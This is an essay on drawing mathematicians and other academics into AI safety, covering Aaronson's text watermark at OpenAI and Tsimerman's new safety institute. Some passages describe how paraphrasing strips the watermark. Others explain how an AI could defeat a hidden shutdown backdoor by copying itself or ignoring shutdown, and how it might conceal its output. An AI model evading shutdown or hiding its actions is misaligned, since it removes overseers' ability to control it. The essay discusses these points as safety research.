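The 2017 lesson cut students' meat purchases by about one eighth, which is a large effect for a fifty-minute discussion. Their opinions changed too. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied the topic agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

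Of the 133 students in the 2017 experiment who had enough receipts to judge, only one seems to have become a vegetarian after the lesson, but many people changed their diets a little.

These results call for some caution. The researchers could not assign students to groups completely at random, and in 2019 the fall among those who had not seen the film was small enough that it could have been due to chance, though it was just statistically significant when cheaper purchases were included. In 2017 the researchers also gave students vouchers for one campus restaurant, and 18 people in each group, about 10%, used them for a meal without meat. Few students used the vouchers, so this test could easily have missed a modest effect.

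The change lasted at least several weeks, but the pandemic stopped the researchers from following the 2019 students for a year or more. Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise a similar experiment at Occidental College in Los Angeles, in which economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% of their purchases to 54%, then slowly returned to its old level by the end of the year. A later study by some of the same researchers found a fall of 5.6 percentage points that lasted three years, according to Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*.

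Hankins and colleagues ran two small experiments of their own in Britain. In Edinburgh, 73% of people who had watched a film about farming and the environment spent a free voucher on a vegetarian or vegan sandwich, compared with 29% of those who had watched a film about renewable energy. But only 39 people redeemed their vouchers in time to be counted. At Cambridge, participants chose between a vegan formal dinner and one with meat. About 20% of those who had watched a film on farming chose the vegan meal, and nobody in the comparison group did.

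They also cite studies in which teaching changed people's opinions about meat but not their diets. The Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, which combined the most rigorous trials of ways to reduce meat-eating, concluded that no persuasive message is well validated yet. But Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that two reviewers of the analysis were critical overall and wanted a more systematic approach.

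### From lunches to careers

A lesson on AI risk that worked as well as the one on meat might change many opinions but very few careers. Eating meat slightly less often already does some good by that lesson's standards, but someone who becomes slightly more inclined towards AI safety has done nothing until they change jobs.

The students who studied charity in 2017 are a more worrying comparison. They read an article in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. Afterwards they were *less* likely than the other students to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. They may have resented the argument or realised how much they would have to give up. Turning down a job at an AI company because of the risk is more like giving up luxuries than ordering a cheese sandwich.

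What students say is also a poor guide to what they do. In 2017 the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying less of it was only 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match. Harvard's figures on career plans deserve the same caution, since they come from an end-of-term questionnaire with no comparison group and no later check on where anyone went to work.

There is little evidence about other audiences. TurnTrout mentions that Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, tested several articles about alignment on readers, and the articles seemed about equally persuasive. If so, the choice of article matters less than getting people to read one, but AI researchers may respond differently from a blogger's readers.

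A better test would be fairly easy to design. A large introductory course could give half its discussion groups a week on AI risk and the other half a week on another topic, such as privacy. Five years later, researchers could look up the students' jobs on LinkedIn, as Gofman and Jin did for the founders of AI companies. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

### What a mathematics lecturer can do

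Barak required his students to be comfortable with proofs, probability, information theory and linear regression. Future AI researchers mostly learn these subjects in ordinary mathematics and statistics courses, long before they choose a speciality. There seem to be no good figures on how many mathematics graduates go into AI, though several students who wrote up Barak's 2026 lectures were studying mathematics or statistics alongside computer science.

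A lecturer who teaches linear algebra to 300 students a year could match the professor in the simple model by persuading one student in 600 to go into AI safety research. That looks achievable, but an experiment would need thousands of students to detect an effect that small, so the lecturer would probably never know whether the teaching had worked. First-year students need about nine years to become researchers, which is a serious drawback if AI becomes dangerous sooner.

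The syllabus leaves little room for digressions, so examples may be the best way to bring in AI risk. An easy one for linear algebra is that researchers can represent a trait of a language model, such as a tendency to flatter, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. Several of the Harvard projects used such directions, and one used orthogonal projection, a standard first-year topic, to detect misinformation.

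A lecturer in an optimisation course could set a problem like this. A company has ten hours to divide between training a chatbot to be accurate (*x* hours) and training it to flatter its users (*y* hours). Users' ratings are *x* + 2*y*, but the real benefit to them is *x* − *y*. The company maximises the ratings.

- All ten hours on accuracy give a rating of 10 and a benefit of 10.
- All ten hours on flattery give a rating of 20 and a benefit of −10.

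The company chooses flattery, and its users fare worse as it gets better at optimising. The numbers are invented, but students who solve the problem will have seen the central difficulty with giving a machine the wrong objective. The problem takes about five minutes and belongs in the course anyway.

Some mathematicians could teach a whole course on AI safety. The *Teaching* page of Elad Hazan, a computer scientist at Princeton, lists both a course on theoretical machine learning, with a good deal of optimisation, and a seminar on AI safety. Roughly the first half of the winter 2024 course described in *About This Course* covered idealised AI systems, such as perfect planners, because one can often make precise statements about them. A mathematician could teach that half with little knowledge of current language models. Barak's own course had less mathematics than his entry requirements suggest,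 and one student said it didn't use "any real math".

### Winning converts and teaching risks

Lecturers who use a course to recruit people to AI safety have an unfair advantage over their students, because they give grades and write references. Students who signed up for linear algebra also did not ask for advice on reducing AI risk. TurnTrout describes educating people as a chance of "recruiting an ally", which is a reasonable way to think about a friend but uncomfortable when applied to a student.

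Schwitzgebel and colleagues faced a version of this problem. Their students had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and nobody told them that researchers would look at their purchases. The only required reading on meat argued against eating it. The researchers replied that philosophy courses often use this kind of material on the topic, and that the teaching assistants presented both sides in discussion.

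They had chosen the topic partly because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that people in rich countries should eat less factory-farmed meat. People worried about AI have no such agreement about what to do. Barak would be pleased if a student joined the safety team of a frontier lab, while others in the debate think nobody should work at one. A teacher who steers students towards a particular career therefore takes a side in that dispute.

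The usual reply to the charge that AI safety courses are recruitment is that professional training should cover risks, just as civil engineers learn why bridges fall down. Teachers of AI seem to agree. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) quotes experts who often said that ethics should run through the whole curriculum, including one who called it fundamental "at every level and every course". This is a good reason to teach how AI systems go wrong, including how they come to pursue goals nobody intended. It is a weaker reason to teach forecasts of human extinction, which rest more on judgement than on past failures, and it doesn't apply to career advice.

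Students may ask for that advice anyway. Before Barak's course began, a reader of *Call for suggestions* warned him that many students would decide that powerful AI was coming, realize it affected their life plans, and want to know what to do. Advising a student who asks in office hours is much easier to defend than telling a whole class where to work.

The meat experiments suggest that teachers can be restrained in presenting a view without losing much influence on students. In 2019, students cut their meat purchases by about the same amount whether their teaching assistants ate meat or were vegetarians. Opinions were further against meat when assistants revealed that they were vegetarians, but students' purchases did not detectably differ. A calm discussion changed opinions as much as one that began with the film, though the film may have had more effect on purchases.

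A lecturer can set out the argument, assign a good reply to it, and grade students on their reasoning, whatever they conclude. For example, one question about the paperclip game is whether an AI that perfectly carries out its goal can be evil, or whether its designers are responsible.

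## Scott Aaronson: a university theorist on leave at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, who gave the lecture on alignment in the University of Texas course, is a complexity theorist. He studies how much time and memory different problems need, and most of his research is about what quantum computers could do. Unlike Boaz Barak, who works for a university and an AI company at the same time, Aaronson went on leave from his university in June 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. He planned to stay a year, stayed two, and then went back to Austin.

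### Fifteen years at arm's length

Aaronson had read Yudkowsky since about 2006 and never thought that very powerful AI was impossible. He objected that nobody could tell him what to do about it. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he told students that a science needs experiments or, failing those, a rigorous mathematical theory, and that alignment had seemed to lack both. Researchers in such a field can't find out when they are wrong, so they risk working on whatever its leaders call important.

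By 2022 GPT-3 had made experiments possible, and a former student of Aaronson's, Paul Christiano, had already moved into AI alignment. Christiano took Aaronson's course on quantum complexity at MIT around 2010 and turned his course project into a joint paper on quantum money. He later left quantum computing and helped start OpenAI's safety group, where he argued that complexity theory mattered. He was concerned about AI before he took the course, so Aaronson can't take credit for that. As with Grosse and Hinton, the younger researcher influenced the older one.

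Aaronson's invitation to join OpenAI came through his blog. He explained in *OpenAI!* that readers had asked what would persuade him to work on alignment, and he had replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious. OpenAI let him work from home because he had two young children in Austin and his wife was also a professor there. He gave up teaching but kept 30% of his time for his students and his quantum computing centre.

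Nobody in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's neat problems could name a person the problems had won over. Aaronson comes fairly close. He had known the general argument for years without acting on it, and the prospect of solvable problems moved him, but it took a company with working models to offer that prospect. In 2024 he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that avoiding the subject for fifteen years now seemed "a huge mistake".

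### The alien who knows chess

OpenAI wanted a complexity theorist because of results like IP = PSPACE, a 1990 theorem about how a weak questioner can check the answers of a much more powerful being that may be lying. Aaronson explained it to Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP. Suppose an alien says that White can always win at chess. No computer on Earth could work this out directly, but we could ask the alien a series of questions, doing only short calculations ourselves. If the claim were false, the alien would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. OpenAI hoped that people could question a superhuman AI in a similar way.

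Aaronson never managed to make this more than an analogy. The proof depends on writing the claim as a logical formula and then turning the formula into polynomials. Two different polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so a questioner who checks a random point will almost certainly catch a lie about one of them. This works for chess because the rules define winning exactly, but nobody knows how to write "this AI is good for humanity" as a formula. In their weekly calls, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked Aaronson for a mathematical definition of goodness, and Aaronson kept replying that he had little progress to report.

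His skills were not much use for interpretability either. Progress there came from trying things out on models, and he thought OpenAI's engineers could do any such work better than he could. He also worked on a theory of how to learn in situations where a wrong guess can kill you. Minesweeper is a simple example, and even that is NP-hard to play optimally, so probably no fast method exists. He concluded that he should start with a problem that was "more annoying than existential", and asked how people would misuse GPT.

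### A hidden mark in text

Most of the misuses he could think of, such as cheating on essays and mass-producing propaganda, require people to hide that a machine wrote the text. OpenAI could store everything its models write and search the records, but the results might reveal what other users had done. It could also train a program to recognise machine writing, but such programs had already mistaken parts of the Bible for it. They should also get worse as models learn to write more like people.

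Aaronson's method changes how the model chooses its words. (Strictly these are *tokens*, which may also be parts of words or punctuation marks.) A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the company's server normally draws one at random. In the new scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone with it can calculate them again. The server then picks the word *i* with the largest value of

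*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the word's probability. Suppose there are two candidates, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.8.

- First word: 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37
- Second word: 0.8^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.48

The server picks the second word, although it was less likely. Other preceding words would give different numbers, and over many such choices the server picks the first word exactly 70% of the time. It does so whenever *r*₂ is less than *r*₁^(3/7). For a given *r*₁ the chance of that is *r*₁^(3/7), and the average of *x*^(3/7) over all *x* between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + 3/7) = 0.7. The writing is therefore no worse, which surprised people when Aaronson explained it.

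The detector needs the key and the text but not the user's question or the model's probabilities. It recalculates *r* for each word and adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)). The word chosen above adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61, and the rejected word would have added only 0.69. In text that somebody wrote without the key, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average is exactly 1 per word. Where the model has a choice like the one above, the average with the watermark is about 1.45. The detector can't identify the watermark from one word, but over many words the difference grows faster than the random variation.

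| Number of choices like this one | Average total without the watermark | Typical random variation | Average total with the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | ±5 | 36 |
| 100 | 100 | ±10 | 145 |
| 400 | 400 | ±20 | 580 |

Real text gives the model fewer choices. After "The ball rolls down the", GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%, and a word that is certain adds 1 on average to the detector's score with or without the watermark. Aaronson proved that the length of text the detector needs grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each word is. If only one word in five offers a real choice, the detector needs about 25 times as much text. In OpenAI's tests, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

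### How people can remove it

In the version Aaronson described to Filan, each *r* depended on a run of five tokens, the candidate and the four before it, so changing a single word spoils up to five terms of the sum. Changing one word in twenty destroys about a quarter of the signal, which leaves plenty in a long essay, but changing every fifth word destroys nearly all of it. With shorter runs, the signal would survive more editing, but the model would favour the same few combinations so often that a reader might notice.

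Paraphrasing removes the watermark because it replaces nearly every run of words while keeping the ideas. A student can have another model reword the essay, or ask for it in French and run it through a translation program. Aaronson wrote in *Archive for August, 2026* that researchers had made progress on marking the ideas instead of the words. This seems to work, though nobody has proved that it must. He also cites a result by Barak and others suggesting that no watermark for language models can be completely secure.

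### What OpenAI did with it

Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype of the watermark in 2022, and Aaronson hoped that the company would include it in future versions of GPT. In May 2024 he was still trying to get it released. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, mostly because they feared that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a rival that didn't use it. California could have solved this problem by requiring every company to watermark its text, but its law covers only sound and images.

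Google did adopt a very similar scheme for its Gemini models, and published its method in October 2024, according to Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). But it restricted access to the detector, so Aaronson's colleagues still couldn't use it to check their students' essays. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it was watermarking Claude's text with a scheme based on Google's, apparently to comply with European Union rules, and that anyone would be able to check for the mark. OpenAI has suggested that it will do the same. So EU regulators seem to have achieved, four years after Aaronson worked out the method, what he could not from inside OpenAI.

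Some alignment researchers have told Aaronson that they care about preventing human extinction, not about undergraduates' term papers. He replies that the watermark raises the more general question of whether one can mark an AI so that people will always recognise its output. That is a fair point, but the watermark is useful mainly against people too lazy to paraphrase, and a superhuman AI that wanted to conceal its part in something could presumably paraphrase itself.

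### Hiding the off switch

Another of Aaronson's ideas bears more directly on unfriendly AI. Hadfield-Menell and Russell used their off-switch game to study when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Aaronson asked whether people could hide the switch so well that the robot couldn't remove it.

He took the idea from a paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues, who had shown how to plant a backdoor in a simple neural network so that only one secret input triggers it. Even someone who can see every number in the network can't find the backdoor without solving a problem computer scientists believe is practically impossible. They presented this as a danger, but Aaronson proposed planting such a backdoor on purpose, so that the secret input would shut the AI down or put it in a safe mode.

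He and Filan quickly found weaknesses. The AI could train a copy of itself without the backdoor, though it would then have to make sure the copy shared its goals. It could also add a rule to ignore any decision to shut itself down, so the hidden behaviour would have to be something the AI sometimes does anyway. The proof also covered only networks with two layers, which are far simpler than any language model.

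### What a leave gives and costs

Aaronson gained less from access to OpenAI's models than from having an engineer to build his watermark and colleagues who thought about how people would use the product. The watermark uses only the probabilities a model outputs, so a professor with a freely available model could have designed it. An experimentalist would have gained much more from access to the models.

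The limits on what Aaronson could say were fairly mild. He signed a non-disclosure agreement and couldn't talk about the abilities of unreleased systems, but OpenAI was happy for him to discuss safety, and he described the watermark in public within months. But he never published a paper on it, and by the time he sat down to write one, other researchers had already absorbed the idea and improved on it. This does him little harm because he has a permanent post, and Anthropic credits him anyway. A doctoral student or an assistant professor who spent two years at a company and came back without a paper would struggle to get a job or tenure.

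A professor who takes leave, as the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman has announced he will, also has a job to return to. In May 2024 Leike and Sutskever resigned, and OpenAI began to split up the team that Aaronson had joined. His leave was already due to end that summer. As a temporary contractor, he owned no shares in the company. A reporter had found that departing employees could lose theirs if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Aaronson said that, as far as he knew, he was under no such agreement, and that he never wanted to be.

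Aaronson's reputation may have mattered more than his research. One participant in the forum discussion *scott aaronson is joining openai to work on ai safety* expected the largest benefit to be the example he set for other academics, who often bring their graduate students with them. Critics suspected that OpenAI only wanted to use his name. Aaronson admitted that he couldn't prove them wrong, though he had found its staff sincere. The critics seem to be only partly right, because OpenAI paid an engineer to build his watermark, although it then put sales first.

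### The group in Austin

The main effect of the leave may be on Aaronson himself. In 2022 he planned to go back to full-time teaching and quantum computing, but he now divides his research between quantum computing and alignment. Good Ventures records a grant of $1,650,000 over three years for his work on AI safety and complexity theory. That is $550,000 a year, a little under a third of the yearly average for Russell's centre. When Aaronson announced the money in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* in the spring of 2025, he already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on this. He wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where anyone in alignment could bring a theoretical problem. Some of its members also work closely with the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.

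The leave also affected students. When a reader of the 2022 announcement had been looking forward to Aaronson's course on quantum information, Aaronson suggested taking it in 2023–24 instead, but according to his home page, he was still on leave that year. He said that letting such students down had been his biggest worry about going.

In *Archive for December, 2025*, Aaronson wrote that he still had no systematic answer to what theory can do for alignment, only a collection of problems where it had helped or might help. He thinks theoretical work is worth pursuing because methods that have merely worked so far may fail against a superintelligence. Sutskever had made much the same argument when recruiting Aaronson. When a reader worried that theorists were choosing problems to look important, Aaronson answered that theory had provided the whole foundation of modern cryptography and that,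 as he was not a software engineer, he could otherwise offer little beyond moral philosophy or political advocacy.

That month he also wondered whether a professor like him should be doing research at all. He called his search for understanding self-indulgent, only a few steps above learning to solve a Rubik's Cube as fast as possible. Perhaps, he thought, he should instead make billions of dollars and spend them on making AI go well. But he didn't know how to do either, and very clever people who had tried had done badly.

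By August 2026 AI systems were solving open problems in theoretical computer science, Aaronson's field. Lijie Chen, one of his former students, had announced ten such results from an internal OpenAI model. Aaronson thought 2026 was clearly the last year of the field as people had known it. The doctoral students he was recruiting in December 2025 will probably finish around 2031. By then an AI may well be able to prove their theorems, so they will be most useful if they have learned which theorems would make AI safer.

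## Jacob Tsimerman and the mathematicians who are changing course now

Jacob Tsimerman is a professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto whose best-known proofs connect number theory with geometry. But he had watched AI with growing concern for about a decade, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies the ways AI might kill all or nearly all people. Some involve people using or misusing the technology, and others involve an AI escaping human control. Tsimerman and Critch presented these outcomes as still avoidable.

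Tsimerman and Critch are old friends from a mathematics camp. Critch, who taught at SPARC in 2013 and co-wrote *Logical Induction*, belongs to the circle around MIRI. Tsimerman thinks there is a good chance that AI will cause human extinction. He would support a total pause but doubts that one will happen.

Tsimerman's worry about AI affected his students before it affected his job. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, reported that he had stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reported that he was taking no students at all. He feared that someone who began a conventional project now would be training for a profession that might not exist. He expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, before a student starting in autumn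 2026 would be halfway to a doctorate.

A student whom Tsimerman turns down can find another supervisor, so the rule probably changes few careers directly. But students also see a famous professor give something up because of AI, and the research on patenting suggests that students copy what their advisers do.

### The medal and the job at OpenAI

The Fields Medal goes to a handful of mathematicians under 40 every four years. Tsimerman won it at 38, after two years in which he dropped the small projects he enjoyed in favour of work likely to impress the committee. He won for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that when many points with unusual arithmetical properties cluster in one region of a geometric space, there must be a geometric reason. A group in France had proved it assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved statement about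 prime numbers. In 2021 Tsimerman, Jonathan Pila and Ananth Shankar finished a proof that didn't need the assumption.

At a press conference in Philadelphia on 23 July 2026, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He explained the timing the next day, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Since he had some publicity, he said, he was trying "to direct people into AI safety as much as I can." So he meant both to work on safety himself and to influence others, and the medal was useful mainly for influencing others.

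Tsimerman told the Toronto Star that AI safety was the most important question of our time and that he could best work on it inside a machine learning lab, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. He thought mathematicians could help understand how groups of AI systems behave and prove that they won't act in unintended ways. He told Quanta Magazine that people need a very high level of assurance when the stakes are this high.

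Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared the appointment to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager. Aaronson's two years at OpenAI give the comparison some support, since he found little use there for his skill at proofs and did his best-known work with an engineer. Others suggested less lofty motives, noting that a Fields medallist has no bigger prize left to win and that AI companies pay far more than universities. But Tsimerman's next move, less than seven weeks later, makes money seem an unlikely motive.

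*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), an essay by mathematicians who totally oppose using AI in their field, criticises Tsimerman's forecasts for a different reason: they leave mathematicians feeling that they must use AI and so make themselves obsolete. This is a fair complaint about tone, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, and a mathematician who boycotts AI has no obvious way to make it safer.

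### An institute instead

Hemmadi (2026) reported on 8 September, in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, that Tsimerman would be scientific director of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). He founded it with Critch. Coefficient Giving had provided the first $10 million. The institute planned to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models.

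It is unclear whether Tsimerman ever started at OpenAI or still has a role there. Hemmadi writes that he took leave from Toronto to work for the company. In *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Jackson writes that Tsimerman founded the institute "instead" of taking the job. The institute will cooperate with OpenAI, other AI companies and safety organisations, but Be Giant describes it as unaffiliated with any larger institution or company. Tsimerman was still a professor at Toronto in September.

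The institute's first full research semester begins in January 2027. It will work much like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Visitors will start by catching up on existing theories, since Tsimerman doesn't want to reinvent anything. When peer review would slow them down, they will skip it and publish lecture notes or blog posts. Tsimerman says they aren't interested in credit and would be "thrilled to be scooped". In his *Time* essay *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he argued that mathematics is critical to understanding the foundations of a technology precisely and rigorously.

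In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser wanted young mathematicians because they had less invested in a career. Tsimerman and Critch have chosen people who already have careers. Under the simple model from the first section, their choice is better, because a geometry professor needs months of retraining and a school pupil needs nine years.

The following estimate of what the institute might achieve uses invented numbers. If each visitor costs $100,000, a semester with 30 visitors costs $3 million, and the $10 million lasts three semesters. If two semesters run each year and one visitor in ten leaves an old subject for AI safety, nine people will have switched by the middle of 2028. The table shows how many years they would work before the decisive period ends, and what the $10 million would buy if it went directly to excellent scientists at the Center for AI Safety's price of $500,000 a year.

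| The decisive period ends in | Person-years from the nine converts | If half would have come anyway | Excellent scientists' years for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2029 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| December 2033 | 54 | 27 | 20 |

If seven years remain, the institute is the better use of the money. If only three remain, the period in which Christiano fears a takeover, spending the money on salaries would do more, provided somebody could find enough excellent scientists to hire. The converts will also need salaries, and the table leaves out anything the visitors discover during their stay. The figure of one in ten matters most, and nobody will know before 2027 whether it is right. Tsimerman can claim only part of the result, because Critch, the staff and the donor all contribute. His name may matter most at the start, when professors are deciding whether a semester on AI safety would look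 foolish.

### What a proof is worth now

Early in 2026 a high school student asked Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal in 2014, whether mathematics would lose its magic once machines were better at solving problems. Hairer answered that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026).

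His answer was soon out of date. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Tsimerman had tried the problem himself and called the result "a really impressive piece of work". In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem. On 8 September, the day of Hemmadi's report on the institute, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems.

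Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof also covers part of the generalized hypothesis, and so part of what the French group had assumed in its work on André–Oort. Tsimerman and his colleagues did not remove that assumption until 2021.

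This affects the argument about careers in two ways. First, it makes the danger easier to believe in. Klainerman asks how anyone can dismiss the possibility that AI will surpass people at every mental task after it has solved problems like these, and he was writing for mathematicians who used to win that argument and are now losing it. Second, it makes the ability to prove hard theorems, which mathematicians spend a decade acquiring, much less valuable to everyone, including people who want proofs about safe AI.

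Mathematicians still choose most of the problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of a branch of geometry, remarks that every AI result in one of its lists began with mathematicians who cared about the question. Yu Deng, another of the 2026 medallists, expects people to supply new theories and frameworks while AI handles the technical details. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (March 2026) urged mathematicians to "own" the technology and called them problem solvers and theory builders. Tsimerman doubts that theory building will stay beyond AI's reach for long. He told Understanding AI that people had first doubted that a machine that could speak would ever do mathematics, and then that one that won contests would ever do research.

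Even if he is right, choosing the statement to prove was always the hard part of alignment. Aaronson had a method for catching a lying alien but no formula for "this AI is good for humanity", and Lean doesn't help with choosing the statement either. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a tool for proving inequalities that returns a flawless proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended. The user will probably notice that, but a flawless proof that an AI is safe might reassure people who ought to worry if its definition of "safe" leaves something out. Mathematicians are unusually good at spotting what a definition leaves out, but they have less practice at judging whether it fits something in the real world.

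Mathematicians can also check AI companies' claims. OpenAI's October papers ranged from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that were wrong, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, and mathematicians spent months sorting them out. Collas (2026) thinks mathematics is better placed than any other science to hold AI companies to account, since anyone can check a proof without asking permission. That holds for theorems, but outsiders can't check a company's assertion that its model has no hidden aims, because they can't examine the model.

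The prospects for teaching are worse. Peter Sarnak, who supervised Tsimerman at Princeton, gave him a series of very hard problems and was quite content when Tsimerman made no progress, because students learn where the difficulties are by getting stuck. Supervisors usually start students on easier problems, which AI can now solve in an afternoon. If students stop struggling with problems, the next generation may lack the judgement that is supposed to remain valuable. There may also be fewer professors to teach them. Two people told Understanding AI about a White House report that argued for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

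Levine reminds his colleagues that their students become AI engineers and that those engineers use their theorems as tools. But someone who starts a doctorate in pure mathematics today to influence such students as a professor is betting that a professorship will be available.

Standing is different because people keep it once they have it. Mathematicians have mostly earned it by proving things before anyone else, and that will get harder every year. Those who have it should therefore use it soon, as Tsimerman has. Older mathematicians may prefer to leave. One, whose successor is the Fields medallist James Maynard, remarked over lunch after the October release that he had chosen a good time to retire.

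### Talking colleagues out of a job

Many mathematicians have moved to AI companies, most of them probably not for safety reasons. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, written by a mathematician in July, favors talking colleagues out of such jobs over recruiting them to alignment research, because they can turn down a job without the extensive learning that good alignment research requires.

About twenty acquaintances were persuaded to put the chance of catastrophe above 5% by being told so whenever the subject came up and by a recommendation to read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Colleagues stared in disbelief in 2025 and still stared in 2026, but by then they also asked what they should do. The conversations sometimes had to be forceful because people kept switching to more comfortable topics. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes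 the mathematician Xiaoyu He as saying that mathematicians have the same habit, coping with "heavy things" by concentrating on enticing little puzzles.

Readers of the July post doubted that a whole book would work without a long preamble. One had more success with a review of the book, and another proposed randomly sending people one of two short introductions to see which persuaded more. This experiment would be easy to run and would give better evidence than anyone now has on how to persuade mathematicians.

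How much good it does to talk someone out of a job depends on who the person is. By the rough figures from the discussion of Hinton's students, recruiting one person to safety work does as much good as dissuading fifty average capabilities researchers. But dissuading someone whose ideas would bring dangerous AI forward by a week does nearly as much good as recruiting two people. The post is about people of that calibre, including some who have run leading research groups for decades. The benefit would be smaller if the company hired a runner-up who is almost as good, which it may do.

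Xiaoyu He argues that AI research is speeding up partly because AI has become so good at mathematics. A number theorist who helps a company train a better prover may therefore also be helping it build the next model.

Wei Dai, who worried in 2010 that most scientific progress brings dangerous AI closer, raised a harder objection to recruitment. He argued that the people with the best strategic sense saw the problem early and entered the field before AI was fashionable. As awareness spreads, the average newcomer understands the strategy less well, and people who join OpenAI without five minutes' thought about extinction are far from being able to help and may do harm.

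Somebody replied that averages don't matter much, since most problems get solved when many technically able people defer to a few with good judgement. Dai answered that even the early people weren't that good, and cited a distinction that seems obvious in retrospect but that nobody wrote down until late 2025. Company leaders can easily recognise some safety problems, and will hold back a product until somebody solves them. Other problems are too subtle for them to notice, so they release the product anyway. Solving the first kind therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the second.

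This argument is awkward for anyone who recruits mathematicians, because a problem with a clean statement may well be of the first kind. It is strongest against joining a company's product-safety team and weakest against studying what a goal or a belief is, since no company is waiting for that work. Recruiters can allow for this by explaining the distinction to newcomers before they choose a problem. The explanation would take about five minutes, but judging which kind a given problem is takes far longer.

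### What mathematicians can do instead

Levine divides mathematicians' responses to AI into three kinds. *Artisanal* mathematicians make proofs by and for humans, *industrial* ones use AI to prove more, and *civic* ones ask which theorems would do the most good for people outside mathematics. One person can take all three attitudes. Levine wrote the survey with AI collaborators. He wants to recruit civic mathematicians to work on AI that people can understand from the inside, steer predictably, and trust to cooperate with them and with other AIs.

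The survey is arranged by field, so a probabilist or an algebraist can quickly find a relevant theorem and open problem. The larger accompanying collection of problems is called MAIS, for Math for AI Safety, and shares those four letters with Tsimerman's institute but is otherwise unconnected to it. Levine also warns that mathematicians once made the mistake of deciding that cryptography, statistics and computational complexity belonged to other fields, and he hopes they won't repeat it with AI safety. A senior professor can help by voting to hire someone who works on it. Levine doesn't promise that mathematics will be enough, and in a footnote he suggests that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest course may be not to build superhuman machines.

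Mathematicians who want a job or a grant have several places to look:

- Christiano's Alignment Research Center tries to predict how a neural network will behave from its internal numbers, without running it on vast amounts of data. *ARC's research agenda*, by a mathematician who is moving into AI safety, judges the mathematics solid but its value for safety unclear.
- ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, supports fifteen small projects on verifying, understanding and controlling AI, with up to £500,000 each, according to ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*.
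- Resolution is a new organisation with an agenda of its own, which readers of the July post recommended.
- The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) hopes to do for AI safety what its founders did in cryptography, where they turned vague ideas such as secrecy into exact definitions.

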